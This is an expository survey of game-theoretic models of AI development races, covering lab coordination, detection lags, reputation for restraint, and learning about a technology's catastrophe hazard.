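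The formulas in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's 1987 working paper of the same title show how large the effect can be. Suppose weapons wear out at 5% a year, both countries discount the future at 5% a year, and a country that reacts buys an extra 0.05 weapons a year for each weapon it trails by. If the rival doesn't react, the lead from one extra weapon shrinks by 5% a year and is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.05), or 10 times the security it provides in its first year. If the rival reacts, the lead shrinks by 10% a year and is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.10), or 6.7 times that amount. If the first small purchases barely reduce a country's welfare, long-run stocks are also a third lower when countries react.

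The two equilibria are the same if an extra weapon is equally useful to a country whether it is ahead or behind, because neither country then has a reason to respond to the other's stock. They are also the same if neither country wants a lead, in which case both stop buying weapons.

### When reacting makes things worse

Players who react can show less restraint than players who follow fixed schedules. De Zeeuw (2024), in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, reviews a model in which several countries emit a pollutant that harms them all. If their strategies are linear, with each country steadily cutting its emissions as pollution rises, pollution ends up higher than under fixed schedules. Each country knows that the others will offset part of any extra pollution by emitting less, so it bears only part of the harm from its own emissions and emits more.

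An AI race has something in common with both cases. A lab that gets ahead takes customers from its rivals, and they may speed up in response, as in the arms race. But a lab that develops faster than is safe also endangers everyone, and cautious rivals may respond by slowing down. A lab that can count on their caution has less reason to be careful itself.

Other reacting strategies can do much better in the pollution model. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, find every symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium of a climate game of this kind. In the best ones, countries hold the amount of carbon in the atmosphere at a low level. If carbon rose above that level, every country would emit more, and the amount would drift up to a higher level. Each country keeps its emissions down to prevent this. The strategy works much like a grim trigger, except that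 countries respond to the amount of carbon, not to who emitted it.

Jaakkola and Wagener show that the linear equilibrium, which earlier research concentrated on because it is easy to solve, is among the worst. In their calibrated example, the best equilibrium closes between 50% and 100% of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and the best possible outcome. Some equilibria are worse than the linear one when there is already a lot of carbon, because every country emits heavily and none can stop the rise alone. A comparison between fixed schedules and reacting strategies can therefore depend on which reacting strategies the modeler chooses.

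Sometimes both players would be better off if they could not change their plans. In a two-stage example from de Zeeuw, the two players' costs are 3 and 2 with fixed plans, but 4 each with plans they can revise. With revisable plans, the first player could lower its own cost to 2 by steering the game into a position that raises the second player's cost to 5. The second player foresees this and makes a different first move, so both end up with a cost of 4. If the second player could commit to its later action in advance, the first would gain nothing by steering the game that way.

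### The two-firm example as a single choice

The example from the previous section shows the effect of reacting most clearly. Suppose the two firms start level at the safety threshold and each must choose once between racing forever and pacing forever. The table gives their payoffs under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, again with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.7 above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at twice its own speed minus its rival's speed, and its payoff is 1 / (discount rate + hazard − growth rate).

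| Firm's schedule | Rival's schedule | Growth of the firm's profit | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Pace | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1/(3 + 0.7 − 1.5) = 0.455 |
| Pace | Pace | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1/(3 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.400 |
| Race | Race | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1/(3 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.370 |
| Pace | Race | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/(3 + 0.7 − 0) = 0.270 |

The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.370, although each would get 0.400 if both paced.

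A firm that races gets 0.455 only if its rival keeps pacing forever. If one unit of time is ten years, then after a decade without a disaster the racing firm would earn about 4.5 times its starting profit, while the pacing firm would still be following its schedule even though its profit had not grown. If the pacing firm could respond at once by racing too, the first firm would get 0.370 from racing and would do better to keep pacing. The ability to react turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which mutual racing is still an equilibrium but mutual pacing is now one too.

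The next table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher hazard. Mutual pacing is worth 0.400 in every row. The last column gives the pacing theorems' result for firms that react.

| Hazard | Race against a pacer | Both race | Pace against a racer | Game with fixed schedules | Equilibrium strategies if firms react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3% a year) | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock | Racing |
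| 0.7 (7% a year) | 0.455 | 0.370 | 0.270 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 (12% a year) | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag hunt | Pacing |

The game with fixed schedules has the same two cutoffs as before, hazards of 5% and 10% a year, so firms need to react to each other to sustain pacing only when the hazard is between the two.

Above 10%, mutual racing is still an equilibrium when firms follow fixed schedules, but the racing strategy is no longer one when they can react. The result for firms that can react depends on a leader that holds back for a while. The fixed-schedule game has no such leader because the firms start level and decide only once.

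### Labs that keep one research share

Gan restricts labs even further. An open-loop schedule can change over time, but each of Gan's labs keeps the same research share throughout. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The main scenario has three labs, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

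| | Labs race | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | about 6% |

The common rule is the single share that is best for the three labs together. The figure of about 4% in the previous section applies if each lab also spends 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of the 5% assumed here.

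The figures for racing are inputs to a scenario, not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the value of a head start until racing labs choose a 50% share. Gan then uses the model to calculate the effect of a common rule. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe to about 4%, and the benefit of coordination is much smaller.

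To explain why racing labs go so fast, Gan calculates how much a month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab would accept it. The three labs acting together would require a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the cost of receiving profits a month later. A lab deciding alone would require about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger from its own research, which raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The remaining 7.5 points make up for its lower chance of winning the prize.

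Apart from a common rule, the one other way to slow labs to the coordinated pace in the model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all three. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

### What could change if Gan's labs reacted

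Gan acknowledges that the results could change if labs used dynamic strategies and could see each other's leads. One such result is that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold. The incentive to break the pledge can be calculated from Gan's payoff formula. Measured in units of the value that a surviving lab keeps even without the prize, each lab's expected payoff is about 1.6 if all three follow the rule and about 0.5 if all three race. A lab that returns to a 50% share while the others follow the rule can expect about 2.2.

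That last figure assumes the other two labs never respond. If they noticed and matched its speed, the lab would keep only the head start it had built up by then. In the calibration, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5, but a one-month head start multiplies them by only about 1.08. A pledge might therefore hold if labs could detect a violation quickly.

Restraint could still break down near the end of the takeoff, because a lab close to the finish has little left to lose from retaliation. Labs that expect this could stop holding back earlier, as in a race for a decisive prize. The end is also the most dangerous stage, with three quarters of the total hazard at full speed falling in the last three months. A constant share cannot represent a lab that goes fast at first and slows down for this stage, or one that slows down only because it has a safe lead.

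Fixed shares also limit what one lab can achieve alone. If one lab adopts the common rule's share and the other two choose freely, the other two lower theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one a common rule would produce. In Gan's model, the first lab stays slow whatever the others do. It can't offer to stay slow only as long as they do, which might give them a stronger reason to slow down.

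The same limitation applies to Gan's conclusion about voluntary audits. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, and an independent board committee, and to have an external auditor or evaluator. The accord has no penalties and does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up as it did before.

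Audits could still make the race safer by improving safety research, although labs would use part of the improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs' research shares stayed the same, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would raise those shares from 50% to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%.

Gan does not model the audits, and the accord does not require companies to publish the results. If rivals saw the results and the audits covered the pace of research, a lab might learn that another was speeding up in time to respond. In a model with constant shares, that information would have no effect.

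### When fixed schedules are realistic

Fixed schedules can be a good approximation to strategies that react when there are many players and each has little effect on the others. *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games* (Cohen and Jian, 2026) proves that, in one class of models, the two kinds of equilibrium converge as the number of players grows, if the links between players weaken fast enough. This result is unlikely to apply to a race between three or four leading labs, where each lab's choices strongly affect the others.

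Another reason to use open-loop models, according to De Zeeuw, is that players may find it costly to observe the situation and revise their plans. For example, a lab with a long contract for computing power may be unable to cancel it when a rival slows down. But the lab could still move chips from capability research to safety work or to serving customers. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and a lab slows down by changing how it divides that power. Long contracts are therefore a better reason to treat total computing power as fixed than to treat the pace of research as fixed.

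Hidden progress, as in the American atomic bomb project, is a stronger reason to assume fixed schedules. The prisoner's dilemma at a hazard of 7% a year describes a race in which labs never detect what their rivals are doing. If they do detect it after a delay, a fixed schedule is still a reasonable assumption when a lab that breaks an understanding with its rivals gains most of what it can from its lead before they find out.

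## Racing to Ruin: late detection and reputation

Slow detection protects a lab that secretly speeds up, but it also keeps rivals from seeing that a lab has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study the second problem in *Racing to Ruin*, released in July 2026 and revised in August. Two firms (or countries) each raise their technology by one level per unit of time until they choose to stop. A firm that stops can never restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. It still profits from its existing technology, though its rival's progress may reduce those profits. The hazard depends on the level of the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped.

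In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the main threat that keeps a firm cooperating is that its rival will speed up again if it doesn't. The stopping game removes this threat because a firm that has stopped cannot restart. The two firms in the paper's example can keep to a slower pace together, but with the same numbers in the stopping game they would race forever. If one stopped, the other would gain 20% a year by continuing and lose only 7% to the hazard.

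### How far two firms go when they can see each other

Fudenberg and Koh's main example is a score contest, in which each firm earns a share of a prize. A firm at level x with a rival at level y earns

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is the prize, which grows with the firm's own technology at rate β. The second is the firm's share, and γ measures how strongly that share depends on being ahead. With γ = 1, a lead of one level gives a firm 73% of its prize. The hazard at level x is λ₀e^(κx). In the example, β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, so the hazard starts at 0.2 and doubles about every 1.7 levels.

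Suppose both firms are at the same level, and one considers going slightly further while the other stands still. Its profit would grow at the rate β + γ/2, or 0.8, but it would risk losing all its future profit at the hazard rate. Going further raises its expected profit until the hazard rate also reaches 0.8, at level ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5. No subgame-perfect equilibrium goes beyond this ceiling.

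To see why, suppose both firms are still active at the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees it immediately and stops too, because the hazard now outweighs anything it could gain alone. The first firm can end the danger for both by stopping, and continuing would not be worth the risk even in the best case, where its rival stands still. Backward induction supports restraint here because the last firm still racing prefers to stop, whereas it ruled out restraint in the ten-release race because both labs preferred to rush the last release. The argument also works for more than two firms.

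The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at level zero. Such a firm, which Fudenberg and Koh call a monopolist, stops at about level 1.9, where the growth rate of its profit, 0.3 + 1/(eˣ + 1), falls to the hazard rate. An actual rival is at level zero or higher, and a more advanced rival makes further progress proportionally more valuable, so the last active firm continues to at least level 1.9. The firms also cannot both stop together at a lower level. If they planned to stop at level 1, for example, each would prefer to continue alone to about 2.3 while the other stopped.

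With these numbers, a firm does worse by stopping first at any lower level than by stopping at the ceiling, so both continue to level 3.5. The chance of a disaster on the way is 78%. At a discount rate of 0.1, each firm's expected payoff is about 7.3 times its starting profit per unit of time. It would be 10 times if both had stopped at the start, and 10.5 times if both had stopped at level 1, where the chance of disaster is 22%. Perfect monitoring limits the race, but the limit can be far beyond where both firms would have preferred to stop.

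The table shows how the floor and ceiling depend on rivalry and danger, with β and κ unchanged.

| Sensitivity of shares to a lead (γ) | Starting hazard (λ₀) | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 63% |

Stronger rivalry raises the ceiling because a small lead is worth more, but the firms don't always reach it. When γ is above roughly 1.8, there is an equilibrium in which one firm stops early, which leads the other to stop before the ceiling too. Doubling the starting hazard makes the firms stop so much sooner that the total risk falls.

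The floor and ceiling can also be close together. In an example from the July version of Fudenberg and Koh's paper, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and better technology lowers a firm's production costs. With a constant hazard of 0.5, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59.

These limits depend on the assumption that danger comes from developing a technology and not from having it. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard remain at its peak after both firms stop. Their upper limit then disappears for the score contest in the second row of the table, because a firm that is level with its rival still gains 0.8 from further progress and loses at most 0.4 from the added danger. If existing AI systems stay dangerous, a firm has less reason to stop building better ones.

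### When a firm cannot tell that its rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

The following example keeps the profits of the two pacing firms but makes the technology much more dangerous. Development raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, both firms discount the future at 30% a year, and the hazard is 50% a year. Because 50% is more than 20%, each firm would like to stop now if the other did. In years of current profit, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these payoffs:

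- both stop now: 3.33
- both race forever: 1.43
- one stops and the other never does: 1.11 for the firm that stopped

A firm that stops first, against a rival that will follow on hearing the news, gets something between 1.11 and 3.33. If ω is one divided by the average lag in years, its payoff is

1.11 + 2.22 × ω/(ω + 0.9).

This equals 1.43 when the average lag is about 6.7 years. If the lag is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, so a disaster is certain eventually. Each firm would stop if it expected its rival to respond quickly, but the rival takes too long to learn that it has stopped. Equilibria in which both stop may still exist.

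If the average lag is shorter than 6.7 years, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still delay, because each would rather stop second. The first to stop loses ground because its rival keeps advancing until it notices. The rival then knows that the danger will end, and stops too. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose more the longer it continues and each hopes the other will give up first.

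The length of the lag determines how much a firm gains by being second. With an average lag of a year, being second is worth about 0.43 years of profit more than being first. With a lag of a month, the difference is only about 0.08. However long the lag, each firm loses about 0.11 for every month that both keep racing, so a firm will not hold out for long to win a small advantage. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

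### A reputation for toughness

In these results, each firm knows that its rival would stop under the right conditions. If a firm is unsure, its rival's past conduct becomes evidence about what the rival will do next, which is how reputations arise. Some of the first formal models of reputation were about firms that wanted to seem aggressive.

They started from Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox, in which a monopolist faces potential competitors one at a time. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, 0.5 if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and −0.5 if the monopolist fights, for example by cutting prices. The monopolist gets more than 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights. The monopolist has no reason to fight the last competitor, so by backward induction it fights none of them, and they all enter. This is a paradox because fighting early competitors might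 seem a good way to frighten off later ones.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. If competitors put this chance at 10%, all but the last three stay out. Even a monopolist that doesn't enjoy fighting would certainly fight any competitor that entered before the last four, because giving way once would reveal its preference and all the remaining competitors would enter.

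Near the end, an ordinary monopolist fights only some of the time, so competitors learn from what the monopolist does. Suppose the third competitor from the end enters, when competitors believe there is a 10% chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. A monopolist that enjoys fighting always fights, and an ordinary one fights with probability 1/3, so the chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.4. By Bayes' rule, a fight raises the chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting from 10% to 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If the next competitor enters and the monopolist fights again, that chance rises to 50%. If the monopolist gives way even once, it falls to zero.

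Even when the initial doubt is only one in a thousand, competitors stay out whenever more than ten of them remain. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result when competitors suspect that the established firm might follow a rule of always fighting. If a competitor's other opportunities are always worth at least three quarters of what it would earn from peaceful entry, a firm that fights every time will face at most four entries when the initial doubt is about one in a thousand, and at most nine when it is one in a million. These limits hold however many markets the firm serves.

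Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more to a firm that can use it more often and with less delay. They expect reputations to form wherever people are unsure of each other's motives and can observe past dealings. One possible example they give is the price war that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States to compete with Maxwell House. The price war may have helped persuade Procter & Gamble to stay out of New York City.

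When both sides have a reputation to protect, both can lose money by fighting. Kreps and Wilson model a monopolist and a single competitor that face each other repeatedly, where each thinks the other might be stubborn and never give way. The result is another war of attrition. Suppose the monopolist earns 2 per unit of time without competition, the competitor's payoffs are as before, and each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is stubborn. In the continuous version of the game, an ordinary competitor gives up at once about three quarters of the time. If it doesn't, both sides lose money while they fight, and each becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn. If both are stubborn, they become certain of this only after 90% of the game has passed.

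### Slight doubt and cooperation

Doubt about the other player's motives can also support restraint. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson apply this idea to a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where players would otherwise defect in every round.

A simplified version uses the ten-release race, in which each lab earns 3 if both test and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose lab A thinks there is a 50% chance that lab B is principled, meaning B tests every release until A rushes one, then rushes every release after that. Otherwise B is strategic and cares only about its total payoff. B knows that A is strategic.

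A strategic B would rush the ninth and tenth releases. A should still test the ninth, because a principled B would then test the tenth, and A could earn 5 by rushing it. Over the last two releases, A can expect 4.5 if it tests the ninth and 4 if it rushes it. At the eighth release, a strategic B does better by testing. It earns 3 from the eighth, 5 from rushing the ninth while A tests, and 1 from the tenth, for a total of 9. If B rushed the eighth, A would know that B was not principled, and B would earn only 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. A also does better by testing the eighth, since it can then expect 7.5 from the last three releases instead of 7.

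Both labs therefore test the first eight releases even if B is strategic. A strategic B earns 30 over the race and A earns 25, compared with 10 each if A had been sure that B was strategic. A learns nothing about B's motives from the first eight releases, because both kinds of lab would have tested them. A's confidence stays at 50% until the ninth release, when A can tell from B's choice which kind it is.

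This arrangement requires A to believe there is at least a 3/7 chance that B is principled. In longer games, a much smaller chance can be enough. A strategic player then starts to defect some of the time as the end approaches, so each time it still cooperates, it looks more trustworthy. In the four economists' model, one player may be committed to tit-for-tat, copying the other's last move. For any given level of doubt about this, the number of rounds with a defection is capped, however long the game is. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behavior well.

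The result depends on what the players are unsure about. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they point out that game theory provides no rule for choosing it. In an AI race, a lab might wonder whether its rival is unusually principled, or whether the rival will keep building more powerful systems whatever happens.

### A rival that may never stop

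Fudenberg and Koh add the second kind of doubt to their stopping game. Each firm is either rational, with the payoffs described above, or of a type that never stops. Trust here means the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational. The firms can stop in two ways, which require different amounts of trust.

The two firms can stop together at an agreed moment, but each may be tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Waiting keeps a firm from being left behind if its rival never stops, but prolongs the danger if the rival has already stopped. Or one firm can stop first and hope the other follows, which is risky if the rival may never stop and may be slow to notice.

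The next table uses the earlier example with a hazard of 50% a year. Two firms that stop now still get 3.33 each, two that race forever get 1.43 each, and a firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 1.11.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 25% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23% | 53% | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
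| 1 year | 34% | 27% | Rational firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| 6 months | 45% | 21% | One firm can stop first and the other can follow |

Suppose trust is 25% and the lag is three years. A firm that stops at the agreed moment can expect 0.25 × 3.33 + 0.75 × 1.11, or 1.67. Waiting for confirmation would give it an expected 1.64, so it stops. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither firm would stop if it expected the other to keep going. Fudenberg and Koh call this the region of medium trust.

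With a lag of one year, stopping at the agreed moment is still worth 1.67, but waiting for confirmation is now worth 1.75 because it comes sooner. Both firms therefore wait, and neither sees the other stop. Stopping first is worth 1.40, less than the 1.43 from racing forever. Trust of 25% now counts as low, and both firms race until a disaster happens.

With a six-month lag, waiting for confirmation is even more attractive, so the firms still cannot stop together. But stopping first is now worth 1.49, because a rational rival will follow soon enough. Trust of 25% now counts as high, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

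Faster detection therefore makes things worse when it leaves a firm little to lose by waiting for its rival to stop but does not yet make it safe to stop first. A moderate improvement in monitoring could end an understanding that depended on both firms stopping at an agreed time. A larger improvement could replace it with one in which one firm stops and its rival follows.

Even high trust does not guarantee that two rational firms will stop. Fudenberg and Koh express trust as odds, so 25% trust is odds of 1 to 3. The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the odds needed to stop first to the actual odds. At 25% trust, that limit is 61% with a six-month detection lag and would still be 25% with immediate detection. Below 14% trust, even immediate detection would not be enough for either firm to stop.

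In this model, doubt about the rival does more damage than late detection. If both firms are known to be rational, a long detection lag makes racing forever one possible equilibrium, but not the only one. If trust is low, the firms race forever in every equilibrium.

### Restraint or toughness?

A reputation for toughness helps a player when its rival responds by backing down. In the chain-store game, a competitor that expects a fight stays out. In the stopping game, a firm that expects its rival never to stop gets 1.43 by racing and 1.11 by stopping, so it races. A company that convinces competitors nothing will slow it down might drive some out of the market, but it gives those that remain a reason never to stop.

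A reputation for unconditional restraint has a different weakness, because rivals can rush without fear of a response. The principled lab in the ten-release race encourages A to hold back because it will rush once A does. The useful reputation in a race is for reciprocity, which means being willing both to hold back and to respond when a rival rushes.

Companies have more chances than countries to build such a reputation. An AI company may release several models a year, and competitors, customers and employees can see whether it delayed one after a bad safety test. By Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning, a reputation is worth protecting when it is used often. Two governments may negotiate over advanced AI only a few times, with much more at stake each time. Governments also have reasons to look tough in other disputes. One that has insisted for years that it will never fall behind may struggle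 to convince its rival that it would stop.

Either kind of reputation is easy to lose. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a monopolist loses its reputation by giving way to an entrant once, and they suggest that reputations are powerful partly because they are fragile. A lab known for restraint could likewise lose its reputation through one rushed release, or even a false alarm.

### Can rivals rely on a reputation?

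A promise changes beliefs only if some kinds of player are less likely than others to make it. Suppose a lab's competitors think there is a 30% chance that it is principled. If every lab would promise to slow down, whatever its intentions, their estimate stays at 30% after the promise. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slowdown if everyone joined in, but a lab that planned to keep racing could say the same.

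Actions that sacrifice profit are more convincing. Suppose a principled lab would always hold back a particular profitable model, and an unprincipled one would do so 20% of the time. If the lab holds the model back, the chance that it is principled rises from 30% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%. But an unprincipled lab might accept a small loss now to cheat when the prize is larger, as the strategic lab does in the ten-release race. Holding back ordinary products is therefore weak evidence of what a lab would do if it were close to a decisive prize.

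Past conduct can also become less informative when leadership changes, as when a board replaces a chief executive or an election replaces a government. Suppose competitors are 80% confident in a lab's current leaders but would be only 30% confident in new ones. A 25% chance of a change before the next important decision lowers their confidence to about 68%. Laws, contracts and published procedures may help because they can outlast the people who adopted them, although new leaders can try to change them.

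Political scientists dispute whether countries have reputations that matter at all. Most of their evidence concerns resolve, meaning willingness to risk war, rather than restraint. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, argues that leaders explain conduct they dislike by the other state's character and conduct they welcome by its circumstances. They see an adversary that stands firm as resolute but assume that one that backs down had no choice, so adversaries rarely get a reputation for weakness. If the same habit applied to AI, a government might attribute a rival's pause to a shortage of chips and its acceleration to ambition, which would make it very hard for the rival to earn a reputation for restraint.

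Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argued that leaders judge a threat by the other side's current power and interests, not by whether it kept its word in the past. In one of his cases, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for Western concessions and let them pass. Press found that American and British leaders did not take later Soviet threats less seriously. Leaders who think this way resemble players in a Markov perfect equilibrium. If leaders do think this way, a country that wanted its rival to believe in a pause would have to change something the rival could see, such as the number of chips available for training.

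Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that past conduct cannot be neatly separated from interests, because others judge a state's interests partly by its past actions. They also argued that studies of crises overlook the disputes that a good reputation prevents. In their statistical analysis, a state's past conduct was closely connected with whether others later started disputes with it, even when the circumstances differed from those of the earlier dispute. This supports the idea that governments learn from each other's records, but it is weaker evidence that they would trust a rival's restraint, since a state that avoids challenges by standing firm has shown only that it will fight.

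## Learning how dangerous the technology is

Rivals in a race learn about the technology as well as about each other. Some of this learning is safety research, which lowers the hazard itself, as when a lab finds a better way to contain its models. Learning from experience only changes what people believe about the hazard, and can make them more or less cautious. For example, a year without an accident gives a lab reason to think its models are less dangerous than it feared, but doesn't make them safer.

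### Waiting for a safer version

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two countries that learn to make a technology safe while they race to use it. Each country is at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. In every period it also decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to deploy. The risk is highest when a country deploys the most powerful version its knowledge allows, and the same version is safer when a country that knows more deploys it. At the top level, deployment always works and never causes a disaster, so a country that waits until it reaches that level risks only that its rival will win first.

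An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster for both countries or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on. A disaster gives each country a payoff of −1. If one country wins, its payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is the enmity between them and is less than 1.

Suppose both countries are at the middle level and waiting, and enmity is 0.5. Each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is 0.25. An attempt that would end the race 14% of the time, by victory or disaster, reduces that expected loss by 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035. Deploying early is therefore worthwhile if the attempt's risk of disaster is below 3.5%.

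A country that is behind has more to gain from an early attempt, because it will probably lose if it waits. In one of the paper's illustrations, countries learn slowly, with a 1% chance of moving up per period. The basic version of the technology carries an 11% risk of disaster for a laggard but only 1% for a country at the middle level. If an attempt with this version again ends the race 14% of the time, the laggard has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 3% chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.9 it still makes the attempt, since losing is almost as bad as a disaster. Solving the model with these numbers gives a 41% chance that the race ends in disaster. If the laggard catches up, the chance falls to 7%, because both countries can then use the basic version more safely.

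At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the chance of disaster is about 7% whether or not the countries are level. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is safer only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance. A leader that expects a desperate attempt by the laggard may also deploy sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a close second is always a danger when capabilities are public.

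Countries can also use a technology more boldly when it is safer, which economists call risk compensation. The next table applies the model to another of the paper's examples. Enmity is 0.3, one country starts a level ahead, and each country has a 25% chance of moving up a level in every period. A country at the middle level can use the basic version at a 5% risk. The first column gives the risk when a country deploys the most powerful version it can build.

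| Risk of the most powerful version | While one country is ahead | If the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait | Both use the basic version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the basic version and the laggard waits | Both use their most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version | Both use their most powerful version | 17% |

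Safety research that cut the risk from 22% to 16% would make a disaster four times as likely. Once both countries are using their most powerful versions, further safety improvements help. At a risk of 6%, the chance of disaster over the whole race is also about 6%, still more than the 4% in the first row. When enmity is higher, countries are willing to use their most powerful versions at higher levels of risk, so safety improvements are less likely to backfire. Stafford and colleagues cite fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have held back for fear of horrific mistakes. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remain.

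These figures describe the safest equilibrium that the paper considers. It considers only Markov perfect equilibria, in which neither country can threaten to punish the other for deploying early. The main results also hold when a disaster hurts only the country that causes it, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when there are more than two countries. In every version, the countries know the risks exactly, so they learn to reduce the danger but never discover that they had misjudged it.

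### Evidence from time, use and testing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how society should adopt a new technology that raises economic growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their illustration, the initial probability of such uses is 20%, and if they exist, they take 20 years on average to appear. The longer none appear, the safer the technology looks. By their formula, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

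Half of the industries that had adopted the technology could not abandon it after a disaster, so it is best to start with a few industries and add the rest as confidence in its safety grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A more productive technology should be adopted more slowly here because its misuse would do more damage, and the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with the long-run benefits. Private firms adopt too quickly because they count only part of the damage.

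Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about the technology's dangers arrives over time, however few industries use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that only use reveals harm, and that wider use reveals it sooner. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 26% chance that it also causes damage of 4 in each. The expected net benefit is 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04 per period, so a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt the technology.

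If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt the technology fully in the first period. It expects to lose 0.04 in that period, but by the end it will know whether the technology is harmful. There is a 74% chance that the technology is not harmful, in which case the planner can collect the benefit in the second period. If the second period has a weight of 0.9, the plan is worth −0.04 + 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.63. If adoption is irreversible, the best choice in the first period is to adopt at about 47% of full scale, which gives the planner some chance of discovering the harm while limiting how much of it would be permanent.

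Irreversibility has the opposite effect on a planner who expects the technology to do more good than harm. Such a planner would adopt the technology fully if it could learn nothing, but the prospect of learning gives it a reason to limit adoption at first. Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, where the evidence comes from research without any public use. Lab learning removes the reason to release a technology early just to find out what happens.

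*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a stage between the laboratory and full release, in which a developer can try an algorithm on part of the population before deciding whether to release it to everyone. A larger test is more likely to be informative, but each additional person adds less to that chance. If a test on a million people were certain to be informative, then with one plausible choice of the model's parameter, a test on 250,000 would have a 50% chance of being informative and a test on 10,000 would have a 10% chance.

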